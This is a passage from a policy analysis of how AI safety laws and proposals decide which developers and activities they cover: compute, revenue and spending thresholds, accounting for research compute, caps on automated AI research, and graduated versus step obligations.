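A run of 10^26 operations costs about $211 million at the chip rent and utilisation assumed earlier ($3 an hour and 40%), so the $100 million cost test would have made no difference at first. If the compute a dollar buys keeps doubling every 2.1 years, the same run would cost less than $100 million after about 2.3 years. From then on, the cost test would determine which models the law covered, and the amount of compute a developer could use without being covered would grow tenfold every seven years.

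That would have answered the critics and protected small developers, but the law would have covered less of the risk over time. Better algorithms also let developers do more with each operation, so models just below the $100 million line would have become more capable for two reasons. Bommasani and colleagues add that monetary cost is hard to compare across developers, and they think compute may still be the most attractive cost measure.

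### Revenue as a second tier

An earlier version of SB 53 defined a large frontier developer as one with more than $100 million in revenue. Legislators raised the figure to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns. They also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, excluded models below the compute threshold, and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a developer by regulation. The higher revenue figure put frontier developers with revenue between $100 million and $500 million in the lower tier, where they do not have to publish a safety framework.

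SB 53 counts revenue from every source, including affiliates. This makes sense if the purpose is to find companies that can afford the duties, since a company can pay for a safety team with money from any part of its business. But total revenue is a poor measure of how many people depend on the company's AI.

The federal discussion draft of June 2026 used the same figure, which would probably have limited its main duties to a relatively small number of leading developers, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes that the draft also added a revenue threshold for "frontier developers", a group that the states define by compute alone. A laboratory with no sales still has the basic duties under the state laws, but would have none if revenue were part of the basic definition.

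### Requiring both sums or either one

When a law sets thresholds for both revenue and spending, its coverage depends heavily on whether a company must exceed both or only one. The FRONTIER Act requires both. Its revenue threshold for a "large" developer is only $50 million over 36 months, or about $17 million a year, so it excludes few companies that sell anything, but it would exclude a laboratory that spends $5 billion and has no revenue.

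The framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June covers a developer above its compute line of 10^25 if the developer passes either the $500 million test for AI revenue or the $1 billion test for AI research spending. The spending test covers laboratories that don't have customers yet, and the revenue test covers companies that earn a lot from AI but spend little on research. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta as the companies that would be covered.

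Anthropic would adjust the revenue figure for inflation and have a government agency review the criteria at least once a year. It also expects that dangerous models may need less compute in future, and suggests that a threshold based on capability may then make sense. The framework would also scale civil penalties with a company's worldwide revenue. Revenue suits this purpose well because a fine of $1 million means little to a company with $50 billion in sales, and a percentage needs no starting threshold.

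"AI-derived" revenue is harder to determine than total revenue. Suppose a company adds an AI assistant to office software that already brings in $2 billion a year, without changing the price. The AI-derived revenue could be nothing, the full $2 billion, or a share that an accountant has to estimate. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, the announcement of the framework, uses the looser phrase "AI-related revenue", and lawmakers would have to choose between the two terms.

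It is unclear whether Anthropic's draft bill keeps the money test. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a company spokesperson told Reuters that the bill represents the framework's proposals. That suggests it keeps the test. But Baker Botts attributes the test only to the framework, and Sacks's warning that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley makes more sense if the draft dropped the test.

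The text may also have changed. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported on 20 October that Anthropic would rewrite part of the draft after safety advocates complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. That complaint concerns the power to block models, not who is covered. Common Dreams' account of Amodei's outline of 30 November describes the proposed duties but gives no figure for how large a company must be to owe them.

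### Two tests out of six

The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act* (Oldham, 2026), proposed as ballot initiative 25-0034, goes furthest in using money as the test. It would require the largest AI companies to prevent or pay for harms such as job losses and threats to public safety. Oldham submitted the amended text to the attorney general in January and asked for the official title and summary that a campaign needs before it can collect signatures. The initiative has not become law, but its design is worth studying because it doesn't rely on any single number.

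A company would have to meet at least two of six tests of scale:

- a valuation above $10 billion, with AI a substantial part of its value or operations
- more than $1 billion in total capital raised for AI development
- more than $500 million a year in AI research spending
- more than $500 million a year in revenue from "AI-enabled" products or services
- a system trained with more than 10^26 operations
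- more than 500 employees working on AI

It would also need to have either its main frontier research site or at least 100 frontier AI staff in California. In addition, it would need a system above a capability threshold set by a new state commission. Until the commission set that threshold, a system could qualify by its compute, by passing professional examinations in three fields, or by working on complex tasks for more than 48 hours without human help.

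A rule that covers companies meeting two of several tests is harder to evade than a single threshold, since a company that hides revenue may still have enough staff and capital to qualify. It also catches companies at different stages of growth. But the tests overlap so much that requiring two protects small companies less than it seems to. A start-up that has raised more than $1 billion for AI will often also be valued above $10 billion, and one funding round could take it past both thresholds.

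Two of the tests also give odd results over time. Total capital raised never falls, so a company that raised $1.2 billion and spent it all on a failed product would still meet that test. A private company's valuation is usually known only when it sells shares. A fall in the market could also mean the law no longer covers a company, even if its models haven't changed.

### Investments in foreign AI

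A government can also regulate the investor. The US Treasury's outbound investment rule, which took effect on 2 January 2025, applies when Americans put money into certain Chinese technology businesses, for example by buying a stake in a private company or setting up a joint venture. Whether an investment is covered depends mainly on the system the Chinese company is developing and little on the sum invested.

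The rule requires notice of investments in AI systems trained with more than 10^23 operations and bars investment above 10^25, or above 10^24 if the training data is mainly biological sequences. It also bars investment in systems of any size that are intended for military use, government intelligence or mass surveillance.

American officials worry less about the cash than about the management advice, contacts and reputation an American investor brings. This is why the rule largely exempts shares bought on a stock exchange, where the buyer gives the company no such help. A $5 million stake from a well-connected fund can therefore matter more than $500 million from a passive one, so a dollar threshold would be a poor substitute for the compute thresholds.

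The compute thresholds create a different problem because the investor has to find out how much compute another company has used or plans to use. Under the rule, the investor is expected to make a reasonable inquiry, but a Chinese company that wants the money has good reason to understate the figure, and the investor has few ways to check it.

In December 2025, Congress gave the programme a firmer legal basis in the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security Act, part of the annual defence bill. The Act extends the programme to other countries, including Russia and Iran, and gives the Treasury 450 days, until March 2027, to write new regulations. The existing lines remain in force until new ones replace them.

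### The case for regulating companies

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that the law should focus on the companies that build the most powerful systems and much less on individual models. Their sample wording would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year or plans to in the current one. They offer it as an illustration and are open to other sums or a test based on compute spending.

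Part of their argument is that some dangers come from a developer's conduct or from a combination of models, rather than from any single model. A developer might guard a valuable algorithm so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Two models can also be more dangerous together than apart. One might be a skilled autonomous agent that knows nothing about pathogens, and the other a weak model trained on dangerous biological data. If only the first is above the compute line, a rule applied to one model at a time may not cover the combination.

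One argument for supervising AI companies as a whole is that they resemble banks. A drug maker's later actions rarely make a drug that has left the factory more dangerous, so regulators can approve drugs one at a time. A bank's products can become risky overnight if its internal controls fail, so regulators supervise the bank. A widely used AI system needs the same continuous attention, because its developer keeps changing it and attackers keep finding new weaknesses.

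Supervising the company rather than each model also avoids some awkward definitions. A law that requires a report on each new model has to specify how much fine-tuning makes a model new. A company could instead report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities in its systems, and again before any decision likely to add more. If a covered model discovers a more efficient design and the developer uses that design to train a successor below the compute threshold, a compute-based law must also specify whether the successor is covered.

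Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a company test to need updating less often, because the group of leading companies changes more slowly than their models do. This is probably true of which companies lead, but less so of the dollar amounts. In July 2025 they suggested a threshold of $1 billion a year. A year later, the FRONTIER Act set its top tier at $10 billion over three years, more than three times as much per year. A $1 billion threshold will cover more companies as budgets grow, just as a fixed compute threshold covers more models.

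One objection is that a developer could divide its spending among several companies to keep each below the line. They reply that courts already deal with such schemes in banking, bankruptcy and labour law, and that an attempt by one of the few leading AI companies would be obvious. This is convincing if the rule is carefully drafted. Ball's own draft statute, the *Artificial Intelligence Transparency and Innovation Act of 2025* (Ball, 2025), adds together the spending of companies under common control and treats 25% of the votes as enough for control. The FRONTIER Act also counts affiliates, but the definition in the U.S. House of Representatives' text mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, that excludes a subsidiary that a company owns directly. A court would probably reject this reading, but fixing the wording would be better.

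Both proposals set the threshold at $1 billion, but the sample wording requires that sum in a single year, while Ball's own draft requires it over 36 months, or about $333 million a year. Under Ball's draft, a newly covered developer would have 120 days from the date its audited accounts first show that it has crossed the threshold. The sample wording counts planned spending, so it would apply much sooner to a fast-growing laboratory.

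A more serious objection is that small developers may one day be able to build very dangerous models. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules would not be enough in that case, and admit they have no very good answer. They think strict controls on who can have powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work, and they put more hope in protecting critical infrastructure. Their proposal is therefore best understood as a way to supervise the leading companies that leaves open what to do about everyone else.

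### How far the California report disagrees

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that "generic developer-level thresholds seem to be generally undesirable" at present. A test based on company size would miss small developers of influential models, and they give the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example. Even Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI may look small by headcount. The same test could also cover huge companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

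But the warning is about generic measures, such as the number of employees, that don't reflect how the AI industry works. A test of spending on frontier AI research does reflect this. It would cover a laboratory with 300 employees and a large computing budget, but not a supermarket chain. The DeepSeek example still counts against the test, because a company that trains efficiently can build an influential model without spending $1 billion in a year.

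The report also advises against using training compute alone, and suggests using it, if at all, as a first filter. It describes thresholds based on risk evaluations or real-world impact as promising for safety rules, though not yet practical. Its main advice is to choose a measure that fits the purpose of the rule. A law can protect start-ups by exempting businesses with low revenue or few staff, but a rule meant to prevent misuse should be based on what the model can do.

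Ball's draft statute applies this principle, whether or not he had the report in mind. Developers that spend heavily on research must publish a plan for catastrophic risks. Developers with at least 25 million monthly users, some of whom may be children, must publish a description of how their systems are meant to behave. The statute uses research spending as a proxy for catastrophic risk and the number of users as a proxy for harm to users, so a company may have to publish one document but not the other.

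SB 53 became law three months after the report and uses total revenue, a generic measure. Because it applies a compute threshold first, it does not cover companies that are only trying AI out. It can still miss developers that should be covered, since the revenue test can only shrink the group that meets the compute threshold.

### Three organisations that money misjudges

Three hypothetical organisations illustrate the effect of these choices. Each trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations, so they differ only on the tests of revenue, spending and investment.

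The first is a laboratory in San Francisco that has raised $3 billion. It spends $1.2 billion a year on research, has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations, and sells nothing. The second is a California manufacturer with $40 billion in yearly revenue and an AI team of 100 people. The team spends $300 million a year, most of it on one model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations that only the company's engineers use. The third is a non-profit with a budget of $100 million a year. It trains a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations on donated chips and releases the weights, the model's parameters, for anyone to download.

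| Rule | Laboratory with no revenue | Manufacturer | Non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| SB 53 | Lower tier | Upper tier | Lower tier |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Lowest tier | Lowest tier | Lowest tier |
| Anthropic's framework | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Initiative 25-0034 | Covered, if its model meets the capability test | Probably not covered | Not covered |
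| Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |

A revenue test fails most clearly for the laboratory. It may have the most dangerous model of the three and can easily afford an audit, but SB 53 doesn't require it to publish a safety framework. Under the FRONTIER Act, it stays in the lowest tier because it has no sales, unless interest counts as gross revenue, which the bill doesn't define. With $1 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would earn $40 million a year and pass $50 million in 15 months. A better rule would accept high spending as a substitute for revenue, as Anthropic's framework does.

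The manufacturer is harder to judge. SB 53 places it in the upper tier because of sales that have nothing to do with AI, which looks like the mistake that Bommasani and colleagues warn about. But the manufacturer has trained a very large model and can afford to test it. The case for covering it is weakest on influence, since nobody outside the company uses the model. An entity test based on AI spending exempts it, even though an internal system could escape or be stolen. The result under the initiative depends on how "AI-enabled" is defined. The manufacturer meets the compute test, and it meets a second test if more than $500 million of its products count as AI-enabled.

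The cost of the non-profit's training run depends on how a law treats donated chips. SB 1047 valued compute at the market price, so the donated chips would have counted as about $316 million and the model would have been covered. The FRONTIER Act counts amounts "paid or incurred", which seems to exclude gifts. The difference doesn't change the non-profit's tier, but it could change the tier of a larger organisation whose chips come from a wealthy partner.

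Revenue also does not measure the non-profit's influence, because its product is free. Millions of people might use the model, some of them after removing its safeguards, and the non-profit could not recall it. Oldham's initiative excludes systems with openly released weights from its definition of a covered system, although a covered company would have to assess the risks before releasing the weights. Even a test based on users could miss the model. Ball's draft counts people who log in to the developer's system or connect to it through software, but not people who run a downloaded copy on their own computers.

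The non-profit's limited ability to pay is a good reason to spare it the cost of an outside evaluation, but its model should still be evaluated before release. Anthropic suggests public or pooled funding for evaluators, mainly to keep them independent of the companies they examine. That funding could also cover the evaluation of the non-profit's model. Whether an evaluation takes place would then depend on the developer's compute or capabilities, and its income would affect only how much it pays.

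## Deciding which research activities count

A compute threshold applies to one model at a time, but much of the work that makes models more capable is never counted toward any model's total. Suppose a company runs 2,000 experiments of 5 × 10^23 operations each to find a better training method, then uses that method in a final run of 9 × 10^24. The experiments add up to 10^27 operations, about as many as the largest training runs of late 2026. Yet each experiment is well below the European threshold of 10^25, and the European Commission does not count exploratory runs toward the final model's total, so the final model stays below the threshold too.

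Compute used to develop training data can go uncounted in the same way. If the company uses 2 × 10^25 operations to test 20 ways of generating synthetic text and trains on the output of just one, it would probably count only 10^24 of those operations toward the model's total.

AI systems that do AI research barely count toward compute thresholds. If 10,000 copies of a model with 100 billion active parameters wrote code and planned experiments around the clock at 50 tokens a second each, they might do the work of a large research department. In a year they would use about 3 × 10^24 operations, not counting those needed to process what they read. That is less than a third of the European threshold, and none of it counts as training unless a model later learns from the text. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* points out that a model's abilities in use also depend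 heavily on access to tools such as coding environments and web search, which training compute doesn't reflect.

To cover this work, lawmakers can either set a separate compute line for each field of research that worries them, or make each company classify all its computing by purpose and attach duties to the part that improves AI. A field-specific line still applies to single models, while a classification covers the whole company, even if there is no finished model.

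### Where the AI Act's research exemptions end

The EU's AI Act exempts most research. It does not apply to models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. It also does not apply to research, testing or development work on any model before that model goes on the market or into service. This second exemption covers companies and universities equally.

The exemption for scientific models ends when the model gains another purpose. A university may share a model with other researchers, but if it offers the same model to hospitals for treating patients, research is no longer the sole purpose. Publishing the weights is a harder case, because the university can't control what people do with them. A free model can count as being on the market only if the developer supplies it in the course of a commercial activity. A court might have to decide whether a university's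 release was commercial in this sense.

The exemption for work before release doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. It also ends if a company builds the model into its own product, even if it never sells the model separately. One of the Act's recitals makes an exception for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A model that does AI research inside the company that developed it seems to fit this exception, but if it wrote much of the code for the company's next commercial model, a regulator could argue that it had become essential to that product.

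These exemptions fit awkwardly with the duty to notify the Commission, which can arise before training begins. A company that intends to sell its model in Europe has to notify at that stage, while one that trains an identical model purely for study seems to have no such duty. Whether the Commission is notified of a training run therefore depends on the company's plans, which can change.

### A separate line for biology

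The revoked Executive Order 14110 set the best-known field-specific threshold, which covered models trained primarily on biological sequence data. The threshold was 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the order's general threshold, on the idea that such models could become dangerous with far less compute.

A field should have its own compute threshold only if dangerous skills appear there at a very different amount of compute than elsewhere, and if developers can tell whether their models belong to the field. Biological sequence data meets the second condition because long strings of letters for DNA bases or amino acids look like little else. Hacking doesn't meet it because models learn to hack from ordinary code and text, so a lower threshold for models trained on code would cover nearly every large language model.

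The compute threshold for biological models is weakest at separating dangerous models from harmless ones within the field. A model trained on viruses that infect people may be more worrying than one ten times as large trained only on plants. Heim and Koessler doubt the threshold partly because data matters so much. Lawmakers could name the kinds of sequence that cause concern, but someone would then have to decide which pathogens to list.

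The reporting duty has to suit such small projects. The $200,000 report assumed earlier would cost nearly three times as much as renting the chips for a run of 10^23 operations. Requiring a short notice, and a full report only for models that look dangerous, would be easier to justify.

The word "primarily" also lets a developer avoid the duty by adding other data. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens of biological sequences takes 1.2 × 10^23 operations, which is above the order's lower line. If the developer adds 2.1 trillion tokens of ordinary text, the total rises to about 2.5 × 10^23, but the data is no longer primarily biological, so the general line of 10^26 applies instead. A better rule would count only the operations spent on biological sequences, which come to 1.2 × 10^23 in both cases.

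Research on AI itself is a poor candidate for a field-specific threshold because it is distinguished by its purpose. It has no characteristic data, and a small experiment on training methods can look just like a small experiment on anything else.

### Accounting for all of a company's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 17 November 2026) sets out how a company could classify its computing by purpose. The proposal would slow AI progress by moving compute from research that makes models more capable to other uses, such as serving customers. To show it had done this, each company would have to account for every hour its chips ran.

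The company would first log each piece of work, with the hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For research jobs, the log would include the code and datasets, any AI agent that started the job, and any further jobs or agents that the job started. For answers to customers and employees, the log would show which model ran, how many tokens it processed and whether the output fed into training. It would also include the conversation, unless the company had agreed not to store it.

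The company would then convert the hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. The conversion can change the result a lot. If a company uses 100,000 H100s for research and 100,000 older A100s to serve customers, research takes 50% of its compute in unconverted chip-hours. By peak speed, an A100 is worth about 0.32 of an H100, which puts research at 76%. Memory speed often matters more when a model is answering users, and by that measure an A100 is worth about 0.6 of an H100, which puts research at about 62%. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish the ratios they use.

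Next, AI classifiers and human reviewers would separate capabilities work from everything else. Capabilities work includes experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and running models internally to help with any of these. The company would also estimate how much of its compute sat idle. Dean and Larsen give this example of the result:

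| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers, where the output does not feed into training | 19% |
| Serving customers, where the output does feed into training | 2% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% |
| Other research and development | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

In a second example, for a company that has slowed down, capabilities work takes 20% of compute and serving customers takes 51%.

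Companies might publish such figures every two weeks, together with their methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of perhaps 30 projects from outside the capabilities category. The projects would be chosen at random, with larger ones more likely to be picked. A mislabelled project that used 10% of the compute outside the capabilities category would have about a 96% chance of appearing among 30 draws. One that used 1% would have only a 26% chance in each disclosure, but would almost certainly appear within a year. The sample would help little if the company described the project dishonestly.

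Dean and Larsen would first put these disclosures in the safety frameworks that California's SB 53 already requires, and later move them to a channel with stronger penalties, such as financial reports. An outside auditor would check the figures. They argue that with extra measures an audit could limit the error to about 6%, even at a company under strong pressure to cheat. If that means six percentage points of all compute, the possible error is larger than the 4% share for other research in the example.

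### Three borderline projects

Dean and Larsen admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" of capabilities compute and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact boundary matters little, as long as a company can't greatly improve its models with compute that falls outside the category. But in one place they count anything with "any positive capabilities effects" as capabilities compute, while elsewhere they exclude research whose effects on capabilities are "minimal". Three hypothetical projects show why this difference matters.

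In the first case, a company trains a model to admit when it doesn't know something. This makes the model safer and also better at long tasks, where one confident mistake can ruin hours of work. Dean and Larsen explicitly classify work with both effects as capabilities research, so the project counts. This stops companies from relabelling ordinary improvements as safety work. It also means that under a limit on capabilities compute, honesty training would have to share the allowance with other capabilities work.

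A company might have a new model attempt thousands of simulated break-ins to decide whether it is safe to release. If the results only inform that decision, the tests don't count under a rule that classifies research by purpose. But if another team trains a model on the records of the successful attacks two months later, the same computing has now improved a model's hacking skills, and the company would have to correct figures it had already published. A classification by purpose can therefore change for as long as the company keeps the output.

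The third project is software that cuts the cost of each answer by 30%. The engineers want to save money on serving customers, and the model doesn't change. But if the company's research agents run on the same software, they can do about 43% more work on the same chips. Under the "any positive effects" wording, this is capabilities work. Under the looser wording, the classification depends on how heavily the company relies on AI agents for research, so identical projects could be classified differently at two companies.

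If each project takes 1% of the company's compute, the three doubtful ones take up 3%. That hardly matters when a company reports using 64% of its compute on capabilities. Under a 20% limit, however, it is 15% of the allowance, which gives the company reason to dispute the classification with its auditor. Dean and Larsen's relaxed view of the definition is reasonable for disclosure, but it would be much harder to defend if companies were fined for breaking the limit.

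A cruder rule could avoid most of these questions. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* begins with a temporary pause on improving frontier models, which a government could enforce by making companies use all their compute for inference. If only inference for outside customers qualified, an inspector would only have to check that the chips were serving customers. Taken literally, though, the rule would also stop any safety research that needs chips.

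### California's plan for automated research

Governor Newsom's report of November 2026 targets a narrower activity, the use of AI to develop AI. According to CalMatters, the report recommends that the law allow the government to limit this practice, in addition to the compute disclosure mentioned earlier. The governor's summary describes the danger as recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

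The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who strongly supports the plan, describes it in more detail in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. He says companies would report every quarter how they divide their compute, including how much goes to AI systems doing AI research. The state could cap that share if it judged the risk unacceptable. He warns that the law would need a definition of AI research that companies couldn't avoid by relabelling their work.

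The definition would also have to specify whether the jobs an AI agent starts count as automated research. An agent with 100 billion active parameters uses 2 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens. If it then launches a 1,000-hour experiment on an H100, the experiment uses about 1.4 × 10^21 operations, or 7,000 times as many. A company that reported only the agent's own computing could claim that almost none of its research was automated. Dean and Larsen's logs would help by linking each agent to the jobs it started. A regulator would still have to decide whether an experiment counts as automated when a person approved it with one click.

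Another weakness of capping the share of a company's chips used for automated research is that the cap doesn't limit the amount. Under a 10% cap, a company with 500,000 chips could use 50,000 for automated research. If it doubled its total by adding chips to serve customers, it could use 100,000. A cap in chip-hours would prevent this but would need regular revision as chips improved.

None of this is law, and the cap may not reach a bill. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra welcomed the report. Wiblin notes that he mentioned standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown powers, but not the cap. Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December. By default, a law passed in 2027 would take effect in January 2028. An urgency measure would take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A bill passed in a special session would need only simple majorities and would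 take effect about three months after the session ended.

Newsom has offered the 85-page plan as a template for federal rules, according to the Los Angeles Times. A federal draft with a similar power, the SAFE AI Act, appeared soon afterwards. The bill, from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities or limit the "inputs to the development of frontier models". The center could also require set levels of human oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) concludes that the bill could in effect ban fully automated AI research, and calls it the first to deal directly with the pace of AI progress. Most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. The draft leaves the center to define an input, so the regulator, rather than Congress, would have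 to decide which research activities count.

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the ability to control the pace of automated AI research through international coordination, according to the think tank IFP. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI dialogue with China to work out joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify them.

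### An international ban on large training runs

The strictest detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would restrict both training and research. The agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The agreement would also cap post-training at 10^23 operations, so that a developer couldn't keep improving an existing model indefinitely.

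The prohibition starts at a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 operations, so nobody could train a similar model, although people could keep using existing ones. At the rental price and utilisation assumed earlier, a training run costs about $2.1 million at the upper threshold and about $21,000 at the lower one, so many university projects would need approval.

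Scher and colleagues argue that the thresholds should be this low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model needs, and setting them too high could be disastrous. They also expect permitted training runs to produce more capable models as algorithms improve, so the coalition would have to keep lowering the thresholds to hold capabilities steady.

A limit on hardware would support the compute thresholds. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. At 40% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about 18 days to perform 10^22 operations and about five years to perform 10^24. A secret project could therefore reach the level that requires approval fairly easily, but it would need many more chips to finish a prohibited run in a reasonable time, and inspectors would be more likely to find them.

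Scher and colleagues accept that the plan would mean giving up useful technology, impose costs on industry and create some risk of authoritarian abuse. They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify these drawbacks, but accept that governments do not yet have the will to adopt the plan. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is far smaller has little reason to accept a ban at 10^24, however well the inspections work.

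Even these limits would not cover many of the experiments that produce better algorithms, because those experiments could take less than 10^22 operations. The agreement would therefore also ban research that advances AI towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. A researcher could break this rule without exceeding any compute threshold, so officials would have to judge the subject of the work. They would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers to find violations.

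## Graduated obligations: the arguments and the objections

Nearly every rule described so far begins to apply at a fixed threshold, so a developer just above it has far more duties than one just below it. Supporters of graduated duties usually argue that a model's risk rises gradually with its training compute and that a developer's duties should match that risk, so duties should rise gradually too.

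Kolber (2016) makes the same argument about punishment in *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law*, which compares many criminal laws to a light switch and says more of them should work like a dimmer. In Arkansas, selling drugs within 1,000 feet of a school can add ten years to a prison sentence, but selling them at 1,001 feet adds nothing. Kolber accepts that the law has to draw lines, but objects to how much the punishment can change when someone crosses one.

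Part of his case doesn't apply to AI. He points out that, on one common theory, people deserve punishment in proportion to their guilt, and a company that trains a large model isn't guilty of anything. His other argument applies better. Society gains more from restraining a more dangerous offender, so it should accept a greater burden to do so, and the same is true of precautions against a more dangerous model.

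### Jumps in capability

*The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* describes sudden leaps in ability, which seem to cast doubt on the premise that risk rises gradually. If a dangerous skill always appeared at a known size, a single line at that size would be the best rule. A graduated schedule would burden harmless models below the line and require too little of dangerous ones just above it.

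But nobody knows in advance how much training compute the next leap in capability will take, so the risk a regulator can estimate rises smoothly with compute, even if the skill itself arrives suddenly. Suppose experts think a skill will appear somewhere between 10^24 and 10^28 operations, with each tenfold range equally likely. The chance that a model trained with C operations has the skill is then log10(C / 10^24) / 4, which is 25% at 10^25 and 50% at 10^26. Between 0.95 × 10^25 and 1.05 × 10^25, it rises by about one percentage point.

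So the premise still holds as a claim about expected risk across many models, but it doesn't apply to models whose danger has little to do with their size, such as the large weather model described earlier. Kolber similarly argues that, in punishment, the law must choose the right thing to measure before it chooses how the penalty should vary with it.

### When half a duty is worth having

The premise that duties should match risk is weaker, because it depends on a smaller version of a duty doing some good, and that is true of only some duties.

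Testing is a good candidate for a graduated obligation. Suppose outside testers charge $100,000 a week, an undetected dangerous flaw would cause $50 million of harm, and each week of testing has a 50% chance of finding a flaw that earlier weeks missed. If a model has a 1% chance of containing such a flaw, the first week of testing prevents an expected $250,000 of harm and the second $125,000. The third would prevent only $62,500, less than the $100,000 fee, so testing should stop after two weeks. It should stop after three weeks if the chance of a flaw is 2% and after four if it is 4%, with each further doubling of the risk adding another week.

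If drawing up a contract and giving the testers secure access costs another $300,000, testing is no longer worthwhile at a 1% chance, because two weeks of it would gain only $175,000 after the testers' fees. Testing becomes worthwhile at a chance of about 1.3%, where the right amount jumps from nothing to two weeks. As the chance rises further, the right amount grows as before. A duty with a large set-up cost therefore needs a threshold below which nothing is required, and a graduated schedule above it.

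A gradual rise in risk is a reason to set a fixed threshold for duties that are hard to scale down, such as incident reporting. If a company tells a regulator that someone broke into its systems but not how, the regulator can't warn anyone else. A full report costs about the same whatever the size of the model, so it is worth requiring only once the risk passes a certain level.

### A step and a schedule compared

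In an invented example, compute costs $14 million per 10^25 operations, the earlier estimate for H100 chips at $2 an hour. Under the step, a duty that costs $2 million begins at 10^25 operations. Under the schedule, the duty begins at 10^24 and costs $2 million × log10(C / 10^24), where C is the number of operations. A developer just above 10^25 would pay the same under both designs.

| Training compute | Cost of compute | Duty under the step | Duty under the schedule |
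|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^24 | $4.2 million | 0 | $0.954 million |
| 0.95 × 10^25 | $13.3 million | 0 | $1.955 million |
| 1.05 × 10^25 | $14.7 million | $2 million | $2.042 million |
| 10^26 | $140 million | $2 million | $4 million |

A developer that enlarges a run from 0.95 to 1.05 × 10^25 spends $1.4 million more on compute under either design. Under the step, it also takes on the whole duty, which brings the total added cost to $3.4 million. Under the schedule, the cost of the duty rises by only about $90,000.

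The schedule also reduces the cost of measurement errors. Under the step, the 30% error discussed earlier makes it uncertain whether any model between 0.77 and 1.43 × 10^25 operations is above the line, and a wrong answer changes the bill by $2 million. Under the schedule, the same error changes the bill by at most about $0.3 million. Developers also gain less from undercounting. A developer at 1.05 × 10^25 that finds an excuse to leave out a tenth of its operations saves $2 million under the step and about $0.09 million under the schedule.

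The developer at 3 × 10^24 has good reason to prefer the step. It would owe nothing and would hardly need to measure its compute, since no plausible error could take it to 10^25. Under the schedule, it would owe about $0.95 million, or 23% of its compute spending, and would have to justify its compute count. For the developer at 10^26, the duty adds less than 3% to compute spending.

Lawmakers could start the schedule at 10^25 to spare the smaller developer. But with the same slope, the developer of a 2 × 10^25 run would then owe only $0.6 million, so the law would require less for models it now covers in full. A schedule without jumps can't match a fixed threshold's requirements both just below and just above the line.

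### What taxpayers do at a notch

The jump in cost at 10^25 is a notch, and economists have good evidence of how people respond to notches. Pakistan's income tax used to apply each bracket's rate to a person's whole income. Suppose the rate was 10% on incomes up to 100,000 rupees and 12% on higher incomes. Someone who earned 100,000 would keep 90,000, but someone who earned 101,000 would keep only 88,880. Nobody should want an income between 100,000 and about 102,300, because they could work less and keep more.

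Kleven and Waseem (2012), in *Behavioral Responses to Notches*, studied the records of everyone in Pakistan who filed a personal income tax return from 2006 to 2008. They found more taxpayers than expected just below the cutoffs, a pattern economists call bunching, and fewer than expected just above. Bunching was much stronger among the self-employed, who can change their reported income more easily. It was also surprisingly strong given how little these taxpayers respond to tax rates in general. At a notch, a small rise in reported income increases the tax bill so much that even people who are fairly indifferent to taxes react.

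Many others did not respond, including about 90% of wage earners and 50% to 80% of the self-employed in the income ranges where earning less would have left them with more after tax. Kleven and Waseem attributed much of this to people misunderstanding the tax or not paying attention to it, and found that experienced filers made the mistake less often.

A 2008 reform let wage earners choose a tax schedule in which the rate changed at certain incomes but the total bill never jumped. The bunching at the old notches disappeared. Kleven and Waseem found little or no bunching at the new points, and none that was statistically significant. This is the best evidence that a graduated rule would remove most of the distortion.

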